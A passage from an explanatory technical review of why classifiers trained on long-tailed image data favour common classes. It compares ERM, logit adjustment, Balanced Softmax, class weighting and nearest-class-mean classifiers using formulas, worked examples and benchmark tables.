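# Why classifiers trained on imbalanced data favour common classes, and how nearest-class-mean classifiers change recall

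## Imbalanced training data, recall per class, and the two classifiers compared

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and in most natural collections of images some labels are far more common than others. In wildlife photographs, this happens because some species are more abundant and easier to photograph, as Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) point out in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*. Researchers call such data imbalanced, or long-tailed when a few classes (the head) hold most of the examples and many others (the tail) hold a handful each. A neural network trained on such data in the usual way recognises the head classes well but misses many examples from the tail.

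Researchers disagree about why classifiers trained on imbalanced data favour common classes. They also disagree about how much it reduces the problem to keep the trained network and change only its last step, so that it compares each new image with an average for each class. Both disagreements depend on what the usual training minimises and how researchers score the result.

### The network and its loss

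Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, treat a network as two parts. Everything before the last layer is a feature extractor $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, the features. The last layer is usually a softmax classifier. It holds a learned weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and from them computes a score for the class, the logit:

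$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the logits of all $K$ classes into probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)}}$$

The usual penalty for an example whose true class is $y$ is the softmax cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, also write it in a form that shows what it depends on:

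$$\ell(y, x) = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s_j(x) - s_y(x)}\Big]$$

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, when the logits are equal, and 0.007 when the correct class's logit is 5 higher. The loss is above zero for any finite difference.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the network with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, each example counting equally:

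$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Class sizes appear nowhere in this formula. They come out when one sorts the examples by label, as Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, does. Let $n_k$ be the number of training examples in class $k$ and $L_k$ the average loss over those examples alone. Then

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, L_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k L_k$$

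The weight $\pi_k = n_k/n$ is the class prior, the share of examples that belong to class $k$. ERM therefore minimises an average of the class losses weighted by class size. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, is also the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In one of Yuan's training sets, the largest class has 500 of the 10,847 images and the smallest has 5, so their weights are 4.6% and 0.046%. Training uses random batches of 128 images, and about 94% of the batches contain no images from a given five-image class.

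Because the average loss weights each class by its number of images, a network can reach a low loss on imbalanced data without learning what any class looks like. For example, if a training set has 990 images of class A and 10 of class B, a network that ignores its input and always gives A a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.056. That is more than 90% lower than the loss of 0.69 for a network that gives each class 50%.

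B still influences training. Each A image now has a loss of 0.01 and each B image a loss of 4.6, so the ten B images make up 82% of the remaining loss. A class with a small weight can still strongly affect training while the network gets it badly wrong. A network with enough capacity will usually go on to fit those ten images too, which leaves the question of why it still misses new images of B.

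Equalising the weights does not necessarily solve the problem either. If each batch samples every class equally often, $1/K$ replaces $\pi_k$ in the sum above. Yuan tried this at an imbalance ratio of 100, and accuracy fell in every group of classes, including the rare ones it was meant to help. Yuan attributes the drop to overfitting, because the network repeatedly sees the same few images of each rare class.

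### Recall, precision and balanced error

The same 1,000 images show why accuracy is a poor score here. If they are the test set, a classifier that always answers A is right 990 times, so its accuracy is 99%. The recall of a class is the share of that class's test examples that the classifier labels correctly. This classifier's recall is 100% for A and 0% for B, so its mean recall is 50%, the same as expected from tossing a coin.

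Balanced error is the error rate averaged over classes, each class counting equally. Writing $\hat{y}(x)$ for the classifier's answer,

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P\big(\hat{y}(x) \neq k \mid y = k\big) = 1 - \text{mean recall}$$

Menon and colleagues use this measure because a classifier that always predicts the majority label does well on the ordinary error rate.

Precision runs in the other direction from recall. The precision of B is the share of the images labelled B that really are B. Consider a second classifier that finds 8 of the 10 B images but also gives the label B to 40 of the 990 A images:

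| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall of A | Recall of B | Mean recall | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 99.0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | undefined |
| Finds 8 of 10 B images | 95.8% | 96% | 80% | 88% | 17% |

The second classifier has much higher mean recall but lower accuracy, and five out of six of its B labels are wrong. Someone screening for a rare disease might readily accept that trade-off, while someone who has to pay for every false alarm might not.

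The standard benchmarks in this field take mean recall as the goal, and they do it through the test set, which has the same number of images for every class. If there are $m$ test images per class and the classifier gets $c_k$ of class $k$ right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_k c_k}{Km} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{m} = \text{mean recall}$$

Overall accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore one minus the balanced error, and papers that report only "accuracy" are reporting mean recall. (The wording sometimes slips. Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, write that accuracy on such a test set coincides with mean precision, but the identity holds for recall. The precision of a class also depends on how many images of other classes end up with its label, and equal class sizes do not fix that number.)

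Testing this way assumes that training and test images within each class come from the same distribution, and that only the class priors differ between the two sets. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*. But if a user's images arrive in the same class proportions as the training set, the ordinary error rate may be the right score for that user.

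### The benchmarks

Four datasets carry most of the evidence. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, made two of them by discarding images from larger collections until the class sizes followed a Pareto distribution, a standard model of long tails. ImageNet-LT comes from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and Places-LT from a collection of scenes. iNaturalist 2018 needed no such treatment, since its photographs of plants and animals are imbalanced as they stand. CIFAR-100-LT is artificial again. The original CIFAR-100 has 500 small training images in each of 100 classes, and experimenters delete images so that class $k$, in order of size, keeps

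$$n_k = n_1\, \rho^{-(k-1)/(K-1)}$$

of them, where $\rho$ is the imbalance ratio they want. Common choices are 10, 50 and 100.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 3 |
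| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 100 | 10,847 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 100 |

Most of these counts are in Sharma and colleagues and in a survey by Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*. The range for iNaturalist is from *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023), and the CIFAR figures are from Yuan. The survey lists 50,000 training images for CIFAR-100-LT, but that is the size of the original set before any images were deleted. Liu and colleagues give 184,500 images for Places-LT, but later papers count 62,500 for training.

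iNaturalist has only three test images per species, so the recall of a single species must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Recall on this dataset is therefore meaningful mainly as an average over many species.

Papers usually report recall for three groups of classes, divided by number of training images: many-shot (over 100), medium-shot (20 to 100) and few-shot (under 20). The exact cutoffs differ slightly between papers. Sharma and colleagues, for example, count a class with exactly 100 images as many-shot. By their count, ImageNet-LT has 391 many-shot, 473 medium-shot and 136 few-shot classes, and Places-LT has 132, 162 and 71. In ImageNet-LT, the few-shot classes hold 1.4% of the training images but 13.6% of the test images, while the many-shot classes hold 77% of the training images and 39% of the test images. A change that raises recall on few-shot classes and lowers it on many-shot classes can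 therefore improve the overall benchmark score even if it would lower accuracy on images in the training proportions.

*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports recall for a small network trained with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. Averaged over three runs, recall was 65.9% on many-shot classes, 36.2% on medium-shot classes and 9.9% on few-shot classes, with 37.3% overall. Yuan's baseline on the same benchmark got 10.8% on its tail classes, so the result is not specific to one team's training recipe.

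Better features help, but they do not remove the bias toward common classes. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, started from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images paired with text. CLIP can classify images without further training by matching them to a written description of each class, and this beat many earlier methods on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. When they froze CLIP's features and trained a new last layer on the long-tailed data, accuracy rose further, but mostly in the head classes, with only a small gain in the tail.

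### The two classifiers

The ERM classifier is the network as training leaves it, with its softmax last layer. Its rival keeps the feature extractor $f$ and discards the weight vectors and offsets. The nearest-class-mean classifier (NCM) averages the features of each class's training examples. It then gives a new input the label of the class whose average is closest:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_{k}\; \Big\| f(x) - \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} f(x_i) \Big\|$$

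Either rule divides the feature space into regions, one for each class, and papers use opposite wording for how imbalance shifts the boundaries between them. Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2019) write in *Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* that imbalance leaves the boundary between two classes "biased towards the minority class". They mean that the boundary lies too close to the rare class, so that its region is too small and many of its images fall on the wrong side. The survey by Zhang and colleagues means the same thing when it describes the boundary as "biased towards dominant classes", because the common classes benefit. When a paper calls a boundary biased, it is safest to check which class's region shrinks.

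There are four main explanations of why the ERM classifier divides the space in this way. Menon and colleagues attribute the low recall of rare classes to the class prior. They argue that the network correctly learns this prior from its training data, but that the prior is inappropriate for a balanced test set, so subtracting its log from each logit (logit adjustment) should correct the problem. A second explanation is that a large network can fit every training example, after which the class weights in the loss hardly matter. Recall then depends on which of the many perfect fits training reaches, and large classes have an advantage. Kang and colleagues attribute the problem to the last layer, where common classes get longer weight vectors and therefore wider regions, and hold that the features themselves may be perfectly good. The fourth explanation is that the features are damaged too.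 Wan and colleagues report that networks recognise rare classes partly by background cues, such as the sea behind a speedboat. Shi and colleagues report that retraining all of a large model's weights on long-tailed data leaves the features of new tail-class images distributed differently from those of the training images.

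## The view that head-class bias is the class prior, correctly learned

If Menon and colleagues are right that the network has simply learned the class prior, its bias towards common classes is not a mistake, and Bayes' rule gives the exact size of that bias.

### From cross-entropy to the balanced rule

Take one input $x$, and let $P(y \mid x)$ be the true probability that its label is $y$. If the network gives probabilities $p_y(x)$, its expected cross-entropy at $x$ is

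$$-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log p_y(x) \;=\; H(x) + \sum_y P(y \mid x)\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{p_y(x)}$$

The first term, $H(x)$, is the uncertainty in the label itself, and no network can reduce it. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $p_y(x) = P(y \mid x)$ for every class. With enough data and a flexible enough network, ERM with cross-entropy therefore arrives at the true probabilities. Bayes' rule splits these into two factors:

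$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{P(x)}$$

Here $P(x \mid y)$ measures how typical the input is of class $y$, and $\pi_y$ is the class prior. Taking logs gives the logits of a perfectly fitted network, up to an amount $C(x)$ that all classes share and the softmax ignores:

$$s_y(x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y + C(x)$$

The size of a class thus adds a fixed amount to its logit. In ImageNet-LT, this amount is $\ln 256$, or about 5.5, greater for the largest class than for the smallest. An ideal network therefore predicts the smallest class over the largest only if the image is more than 256 times as typical of the smallest.

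Balanced error calls for a different rule. For a classifier with answer $\hat{y}(x)$, mean recall is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\int_{\hat{y}(x)=k} P(x \mid k)\,dx \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\int P\big(x \mid \hat{y}(x)\big)\,dx$$

Each input contributes the density of whichever class the rule picks, so the best rule picks the class with the largest $P(x \mid y)$. The priors have dropped out. In terms of the ideal network's logits, the rule is

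$$\hat{y}_{\text{bal}}(x) = \arg\max_y P(x \mid y) = \arg\max_y \big[s_y(x) - \log \pi_y\big]$$

If the network has learned the true probabilities, correcting the head-class bias takes only one number per class, and the features and weight vectors can stay as they are.

### Two normal classes in proportions 95 to 5

Let the input be a single number. Common examples make up 95% of the data and follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. Rare examples make up the other 5% and follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and the same variance. The log of the ratio between the two densities is

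$$\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{rare})}{P(x \mid \text{common})} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

Adding the log ratio of the priors, $\ln(0.05/0.95) = -\ln 19$, gives the log-odds that an example is rare, $2x - \ln 19$. ERM predicts "rare" when this is positive, or when $x$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19$, about 1.47. The balanced rule leaves out the prior and predicts "rare" when $x$ exceeds 0.

| Rule | Threshold | Recall, rare | Recall, common | Mean recall | Accuracy | Precision, rare |
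|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.47 | 32% | 99.3% | 66% | 96% | 71% |
| Balanced | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 22% |

ERM's threshold lies beyond the rare class's mean, +1. An input at that mean has only a 28% chance of being rare, because the common class is so large that even its tail outnumbers the rare class there. Labelling the input common therefore maximises expected accuracy. Out of 10,000 examples, moving the threshold to 0 finds about 260 more of the 500 rare ones but mislabels about 1,440 more of the common ones. This loss of precision matters to the case for keeping ERM.

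At the balanced threshold, the probability of the rare class is exactly 5%, its prior. In any two-class problem, the classifier with the lowest balanced error predicts the rare class whenever that class's probability is at least its prior (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2024, *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*). The usual 50% cutoff is right only for ordinary accuracy.

The balanced threshold is also the midpoint between the two true means. When every class is normal with the same variance in all directions, the density $P(x \mid y)$ depends only on the distance from $x$ to the mean of class $y$, so the class with the largest density is the class with the nearest mean. A nearest-class-mean classifier that uses the true means then has the lowest possible balanced error, and it doesn't need the class frequencies. This equivalence fails when the classes have different spreads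 or the means are estimated from only a few examples.

### Correcting the logits after training or during it

Post-hoc logit adjustment applies the balanced rule to a network that someone has already trained in the usual way. It leaves the network alone and changes the answer to

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \big[s_y(x) - \tau\log\pi_y\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number. The derivation gives $\tau = 1$. Menon and colleagues allow other values because the probabilities that neural networks produce are often too extreme. Subtracting $\tau\log\pi_y$ ranks the classes in the same order as dividing every logit by $\tau$ first and then subtracting $\log\pi_y$ once, so a $\tau$ above 1 treats the network as overconfident. In the example above, suppose that a network's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, $4x - 2\ln 19$. Adjusting with $\tau = 1$ moves the threshold only to 0.74, where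 rare recall is 60%. With $\tau = 2$ it reaches 0.

Menon and colleagues do not present the version with $\tau = 1$ as new. They trace it to work on decision thresholds by Fawcett and Provost in 1996, Provost in 2000 and Maloof in 2003, and to King and Zeng's 2001 paper on logistic regression for rare events. Zhou and Liu in 2006 and Collell and colleagues in 2016 had already explored it for more than two classes. What Menon and colleagues added was the tuned version for neural networks, and a training loss with the same offset inside it:

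$$\ell(y, x) = -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x) + \tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x) + \tau\log\pi_j}} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau} e^{s_j(x) - s_y(x)}\Big]$$

The loss adds the log prior to the logits during training, whereas the post-hoc rule subtracts it at test time. The two are consistent because the added offset already accounts for class frequency during training, so the network's own logits don't have to, and the offset is removed at test time. With priors of 95% and 5% and equal logits, the loss is 3.0 on a rare example and 0.05 on a common one, whereas ordinary cross-entropy gives 0.69 for both. To reduce the loss on rare examples, the network must push the rare class's logit well above the common class's on those examples.

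With $\tau = 1$ this is the loss that Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, call Balanced Softmax:

$$\ell(y, x) = -\log\frac{n_y\, e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_j n_j\, e^{s_j(x)}}$$

They derive it by assuming that $P(x \mid y)$ is the same in training and test, and that the plain softmax should give the probabilities for a balanced test set. Bayes' rule then determines the training probabilities. A second derivation, from a bound on the error for new examples, gave $n_y^{1/4}$ instead of $n_y$. The full count worked best in their experiments, which they take as a sign that the bound may be loose.

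Minimising the loss is equivalent to training an ordinary classifier with logits $s_y + \tau\log\pi_y$ and then subtracting the offset to make a prediction, as the post-hoc rule does. Menon and colleagues expect no difference between the two methods for a convex problem, such as fitting only the last layer. A full neural network may reach a different solution with each.

Using both at once corrects for the prior twice. In the 95-to-5 example, the threshold would be −1.47, with 99.3% recall for the rare class and 32% for the common one, the reverse of the recalls under ERM. Ren and colleagues found a related problem when they combined Balanced Softmax with batches that sample every class equally often. When the loss is near zero, the combination weights a class by $1/n_y^2$ where $1/n_y$ would be enough, and performance can fall.

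### Fisher consistency, and why dividing the weights lacks it

A loss is Fisher consistent for the balanced error if the classifier that minimises its expected value, over the true distribution and over all possible scoring functions, also has the lowest possible balanced error. This is a promise about unlimited data. Menon and colleagues prove it for a whole family of losses, in which each class has a weight $\alpha_y$ and each pair of classes a margin $\Delta_{yj}$:

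$$\ell(y, x) = \alpha_y\log\Big[1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{\Delta_{yj}}\, e^{s_j(x) - s_y(x)}\Big], \qquad \alpha_y = \frac{\delta_y}{\pi_y}, \quad \Delta_{yj} = \log\frac{\delta_j}{\delta_y}$$

for any positive numbers $\delta_y$. The margins have the same effect as adding $\log\delta_y$ to each logit during training, and the weights have the same effect as changing the share of each class in the data from $\pi_y$ to something proportional to $\pi_y\alpha_y$. At the minimum, then,

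$$s_y(x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log\frac{\pi_y\alpha_y}{\delta_y} + C(x)$$

and the middle term vanishes when $\alpha_y = \delta_y/\pi_y$. Setting $\delta_y = \pi_y$ gives the logit-adjusted loss. Setting $\delta_y = 1$ gives the much older method of weighting each example by one over its class prior. Weighting by $1/\pi_y$ and also adding the full margin leaves $-\log\pi_y$ in the logits, the same double correction as before.

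Whether a method is consistent depends on which error it is meant to minimise. Class weighting is consistent for the balanced error, but Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Balancing the Scales* that it is not consistent for the ordinary error rate.

Weight normalisation, which Kang and colleagues proposed, divides each class's weight vector by its own length raised to a power $\tau$. A variant divides by the class prior. Both corrections multiply the logit, whereas the correction from Bayes' rule is added to it. Suppose the rare class has a logit of −1 and the common class a logit of +1, with priors of 5% and 95%. Logit adjustment changes these logits to 2.0 and 1.05, so the classifier picks the rare class. Dividing by positive numbers cannot change a logit's sign, so the rare class would still score lower whatever the divisors were. Dividing by the priors widens the gap, because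 the rare class's logit becomes −20.

Now add 2 to both logits. They become 1 and 3, and the softmax probabilities are exactly what they were. Dividing by the priors now gives 20 and 3.2, and the rare class wins easily. The same probabilities have led to opposite answers, which no rule based on Bayes' theorem could do. (The method also needs rare classes to have shorter weight vectors in the first place, which depends on the optimiser.)

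### How far the correction gets

Menon and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data, for which the lowest possible balanced error can be calculated. They drew points in the plane from two normal distributions with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), made the first class 5% of the data, and trained linear classifiers on 10,000 points, repeating this 100 times. If the variance is 1, the lowest possible balanced error is 7.9%, while an ideal ERM classifier has 18.1%. The logit-adjusted loss and post-hoc adjustment with a suitable $\tau$ both came close to the lowest possible error, but weight normalisation raised the error no matter how much was applied.

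The ranking was less consistent on images. The table gives balanced error in percent, averaged over five runs. CIFAR-10-LT is a ten-class version of CIFAR-100-LT, and both have an imbalance ratio of 100 here. "Tuned" means the best value of $\tau$ in hindsight.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.16 | 61.64 | 53.11 | 38.66 |
| Weight normalisation, τ = 1 | 24.02 | 58.89 | 52.00 | 48.05 |
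| Weight normalisation, tuned | 21.50 | 58.76 | 49.37 | 34.10 |
| Adaptive margin loss | 26.65 | 60.40 | 52.15 | 35.42 |
| Equalised loss | 26.02 | 57.26 | 54.02 | 38.37 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment, τ = 1 | 22.60 | 58.24 | 49.66 | 33.98 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment, tuned | 19.08 | 57.90 | 49.56 | 33.80 |
| Logit-adjusted loss, τ = 1 | 22.33 | 56.11 | 48.89 | 33.64 |

The adaptive margin loss adjusts only for how rare the true class is, and the equalised loss only for how common the competing classes are, so neither is consistent. The logit-adjusted loss beats both on all four datasets. But tuned weight normalisation, which is also inconsistent, does slightly better than both post-hoc versions of logit adjustment on ImageNet-LT. And when Menon and colleagues added the adaptive margin to their own loss, a combination with no consistency guarantee, the error on iNaturalist fell from 33.64%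 to 31.56% while the error on ImageNet-LT rose to 51.25%. Consistency seems useful mainly for choosing which losses to try.

These averages conceal which classes gained. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, reran the main methods and reported recall by group, in percent:

| Dataset and method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
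| ImageNet-LT, ERM | 66.0 | 38.1 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
| ImageNet-LT, post hoc | 61.4 | 47.6 | 28.2 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-LT, Balanced Softmax | 62.1 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Places-LT, ERM | 38.5 | 18.3 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| Places-LT, post hoc | 36.1 | 28.5 | 17.9 | 29.2 |
| Places-LT, Balanced Softmax | 36.7 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018, ERM | 75.3 | 66.2 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| iNaturalist 2018, post hoc | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
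| iNaturalist 2018, Balanced Softmax | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.4 |

The post-hoc rows are the most direct test of the prior explanation, because the method changes only one number per class. On iNaturalist, the gap between many-shot and few-shot species disappears, so the prior is enough to account for it. The gap only shrinks from 57 points to 33 on ImageNet-LT and from 35 to 18 on Places-LT, so something else also keeps recall low on the rare classes of those two datasets. Part of the cause may be that a few images give little information about what a class looks like, which is consistent with the prior view. However, iNaturalist's few-shot species have no more images than ImageNet-LT's few-shot classes.

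The offset helps the rarest classes even less on a harder dataset. Zhu and colleagues cropped objects out of LVIS, a collection of annotated scenes, to make a dataset of 1,203 classes with an imbalance ratio of 50,550. Balanced Softmax raised recall from 9.0% to 23.9% on medium-shot classes, but only from 0.3% to 2.4% on few-shot classes.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 has refined

Recent papers appear to disagree about the size of the offset. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves that the logit-adjusted loss is consistent for the balanced error only at $\tau = 1$. Zhu and colleagues found that $\tau = 1$ did not give the highest mean recall on most of their datasets, and on Places-LT they got the best result at $\tau = 1.3$.

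The theorem and the experiments can both be right, since the theorem assumes unlimited data and the experiments had little. Zhu and colleagues also measured how much probability their ERM networks gave each class. A network that had learned the true probabilities would, averaged over the training images, give each class about its actual share. Their networks gave few-shot classes 13% less than their share on ImageNet-LT, and 72% less on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. So the networks exaggerated the prior, and removing it once was not always enough.

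The gains from a larger offset are small. Mean recall rose from 51.1% to 51.6% on ImageNet-LT, from 29.4% to 30.1% on Places-LT and from 69.4% to 70.2% on iNaturalist. Zhu and colleagues appear to have chosen the Places-LT offset by its recall on the test images, which would slightly inflate that result. Raising the offset to 1.6 on Places-LT made recall nearly equal across the three groups, at 31.2%, 29.7% and 29.4%, and lowered mean recall by only half a point compared with an offset of 1.3.

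Cortes, Mohri and Zhong also studied classifiers that cannot represent every possible scoring function. They constructed a two-dimensional problem, with linear classifiers of fixed weight length, in which minimising the logit-adjusted loss does not give the classifier with the lowest balanced error, even at $\tau = 1$. For richer families, they prove that if the expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best, the error summed over classes is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}/\pi_{\min}$ of its best, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the prior of the smallest class. In ImageNet-LT, $1/\pi_{\min}$ is about 23,000. The summed error over its 1,000 classes cannot exceed 1,000 anyway, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.001.

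They propose two replacements. The first keeps the offset but changes the shape of the loss, which allows an offset of $\log\pi_y/(1-q)$, for $q$ between 0 and 1, without losing consistency. The second combines class weights with a separate margin for each class. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, balanced error was 61.5% for ERM, 56.2% for the logit-adjusted loss, 53.7% for the first replacement and 54.0% for the second. Plain class weighting is also consistent, but its error was 62.2%, worse than ERM, because class weights lose their effect once a network fits its training data almost perfectly.

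Others question whether one fixed offset per class is enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, show that a fixed offset restores the ideal ranking when the network's error is constant within each class. But suppose a rare species needs at least 3 added to its logit to rank correctly above a competitor in one kind of photograph, while in another kind, adding more than 1 would wrongly rank it above the same competitor. No fixed offset works for both, so the correction has to depend on the input. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) explores attaching small modules to the network that estimate the class-frequency signal from its features, so that the correction does not need class counts.

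### What the correction assumes

Subtracting the log prior gives the balanced rule only if the network's probabilities are accurate. In *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) stress calibration, a weaker but still necessary condition. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. They found that models trained with Balanced Softmax are poorly calibrated by default. They improved calibration with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels and leaves the class priors unchanged.

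Subtracting the log priors from a calibrated network's logits does not guarantee a useful classifier. In the 95-to-5 example, a network that ignores its input and always reports 95% and 5% is perfectly calibrated, but subtracting the log priors makes its two logits equal, so it favours neither class. The correction can only use what the network has learned about $P(x \mid y)$, and for a rare class that depends on how many examples of it there were. Aghbalou and colleagues prove an error bound for training on the balanced risk that shrinks, apart from constants and logarithms, as $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $p$ is the prior of the rare class. With 100,000 examples of which 0.1% are rare, $np$ is 100, and the bound is comparable to that of a balanced problem with a few hundred examples at most.

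The other assumption is that $P(x \mid y)$ is the same in training and test. This holds for datasets made by randomly deleting images from a larger collection, such as CIFAR-100-LT, but it can fail elsewhere. If a hospital trains a classifier on advanced cases of a rare disease and then uses it to screen the general public, the disease changes both in frequency and in how it looks on a scan. An offset can only correct for the change in frequency.

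When the assumption holds, the logits can be corrected for any class proportions in the test set, not only balanced ones. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues give the general form, which adds $\log(\pi_y^{\text{test}}/\pi_y^{\text{train}})$ to each logit. If the test proportions in the 95-to-5 example are 80 to 20, the best threshold for accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4$, about 0.69. If they are 95 to 5, as in training, the correction is zero and ERM's threshold is already the best one.

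## The view that training to zero loss lets large classes dominate small ones

The Bayes argument treats the training loss as a guide to how a network will do on new inputs. The loss stops being a guide once a large network fits every training image, because it then approaches zero however many new images the network gets wrong. If the loss $L_k$ of every class goes to zero, so does the weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k L_k$, for any positive weights $\alpha_k$. The network's performance on new images then depends on which perfect fit gradient descent finds.

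### Why class weights fade during training

Cross-entropy has no minimum on data that a classifier can separate. For a linear classifier with two classes, let $R$ be the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If a training example lies on the correct side of the boundary at distance $m$, the logit of its class exceeds the other logit by $Rm$, and when $Rm$ is large, the loss on that example is about $e^{-Rm}$. Increasing $R$ lowers the loss on every example without moving the boundary, so gradient descent keeps increasing $R$.

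As $R$ grows, the examples closest to the boundary account for nearly all of the loss. An example at distance 1 has about 150 times the loss of an example at distance 2 when $R = 5$, and almost 500 million times the loss when $R = 20$. The boundary therefore moves towards the position where the closest examples are as far away as possible, which is the boundary of the maximum-margin classifier. Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2017.

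A class weight of 100 on the rare class changes the loss of a rare example to

$$100\,e^{-Rm} = e^{-R\,(m - 4.6/R)}$$

The weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $4.6/R$. If the closest example of each class lies at distance 1 from the midpoint between them, the weight shifts the boundary by about 0.23 when $R$ is 10 and by 0.023 when $R$ is 100. Showing the network each rare example 100 times has the same effect, which shrinks as $R$ grows.

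This theory covers linear classifiers. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether deep networks behave the same way. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. For each of the 17 weightings, they labelled the test images by majority vote over networks trained from nine random starts. On an average image, 82% of the weightings gave the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starts, 78% agreed.

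The effect of the class weights faded slowly. People usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but on a sentence-pair task, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weightings. Class weights can therefore still help someone who stops early. An L2 penalty, which discourages long weight vectors, also preserved some of the effect, as expected if the fading comes from the growth of $R$. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not limit the length of the network's weights, preserved none. Batch normalisation preserved some, though Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

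Removing images had a lasting effect, unlike weighting the loss. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks labelled more test images as the other class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. A one-dimensional case shows why the number of examples can matter even if their weights do not. If a common class has mean −3, a rare class has mean +3, and both have variance 1, the rightmost of 500 common examples lies at 0.04 on average, and the leftmost of five rare examples at 1.84. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between them, at 0.94, although the best boundary for balanced error is at 0. The larger class has more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller class.

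### Class sums in a high-dimensional model

The features of a neural network have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where large classes can do more damage. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, calculated the damage for inputs that have many more dimensions than there are training examples. In their model, an input of class $k$ is its class mean $\mu_k$ plus normal noise:

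$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\mu_k, \tfrac{1}{d} I\Big), \qquad \|\mu_k\|^2 = \frac{a_k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $a_k$ is the signal strength of the class. The class means are at right angles to one another. With 100,000 dimensions and a signal strength of 1, the noise in each example is about 18 times as long as the class mean, so the classifier must average over many examples to find the signal.

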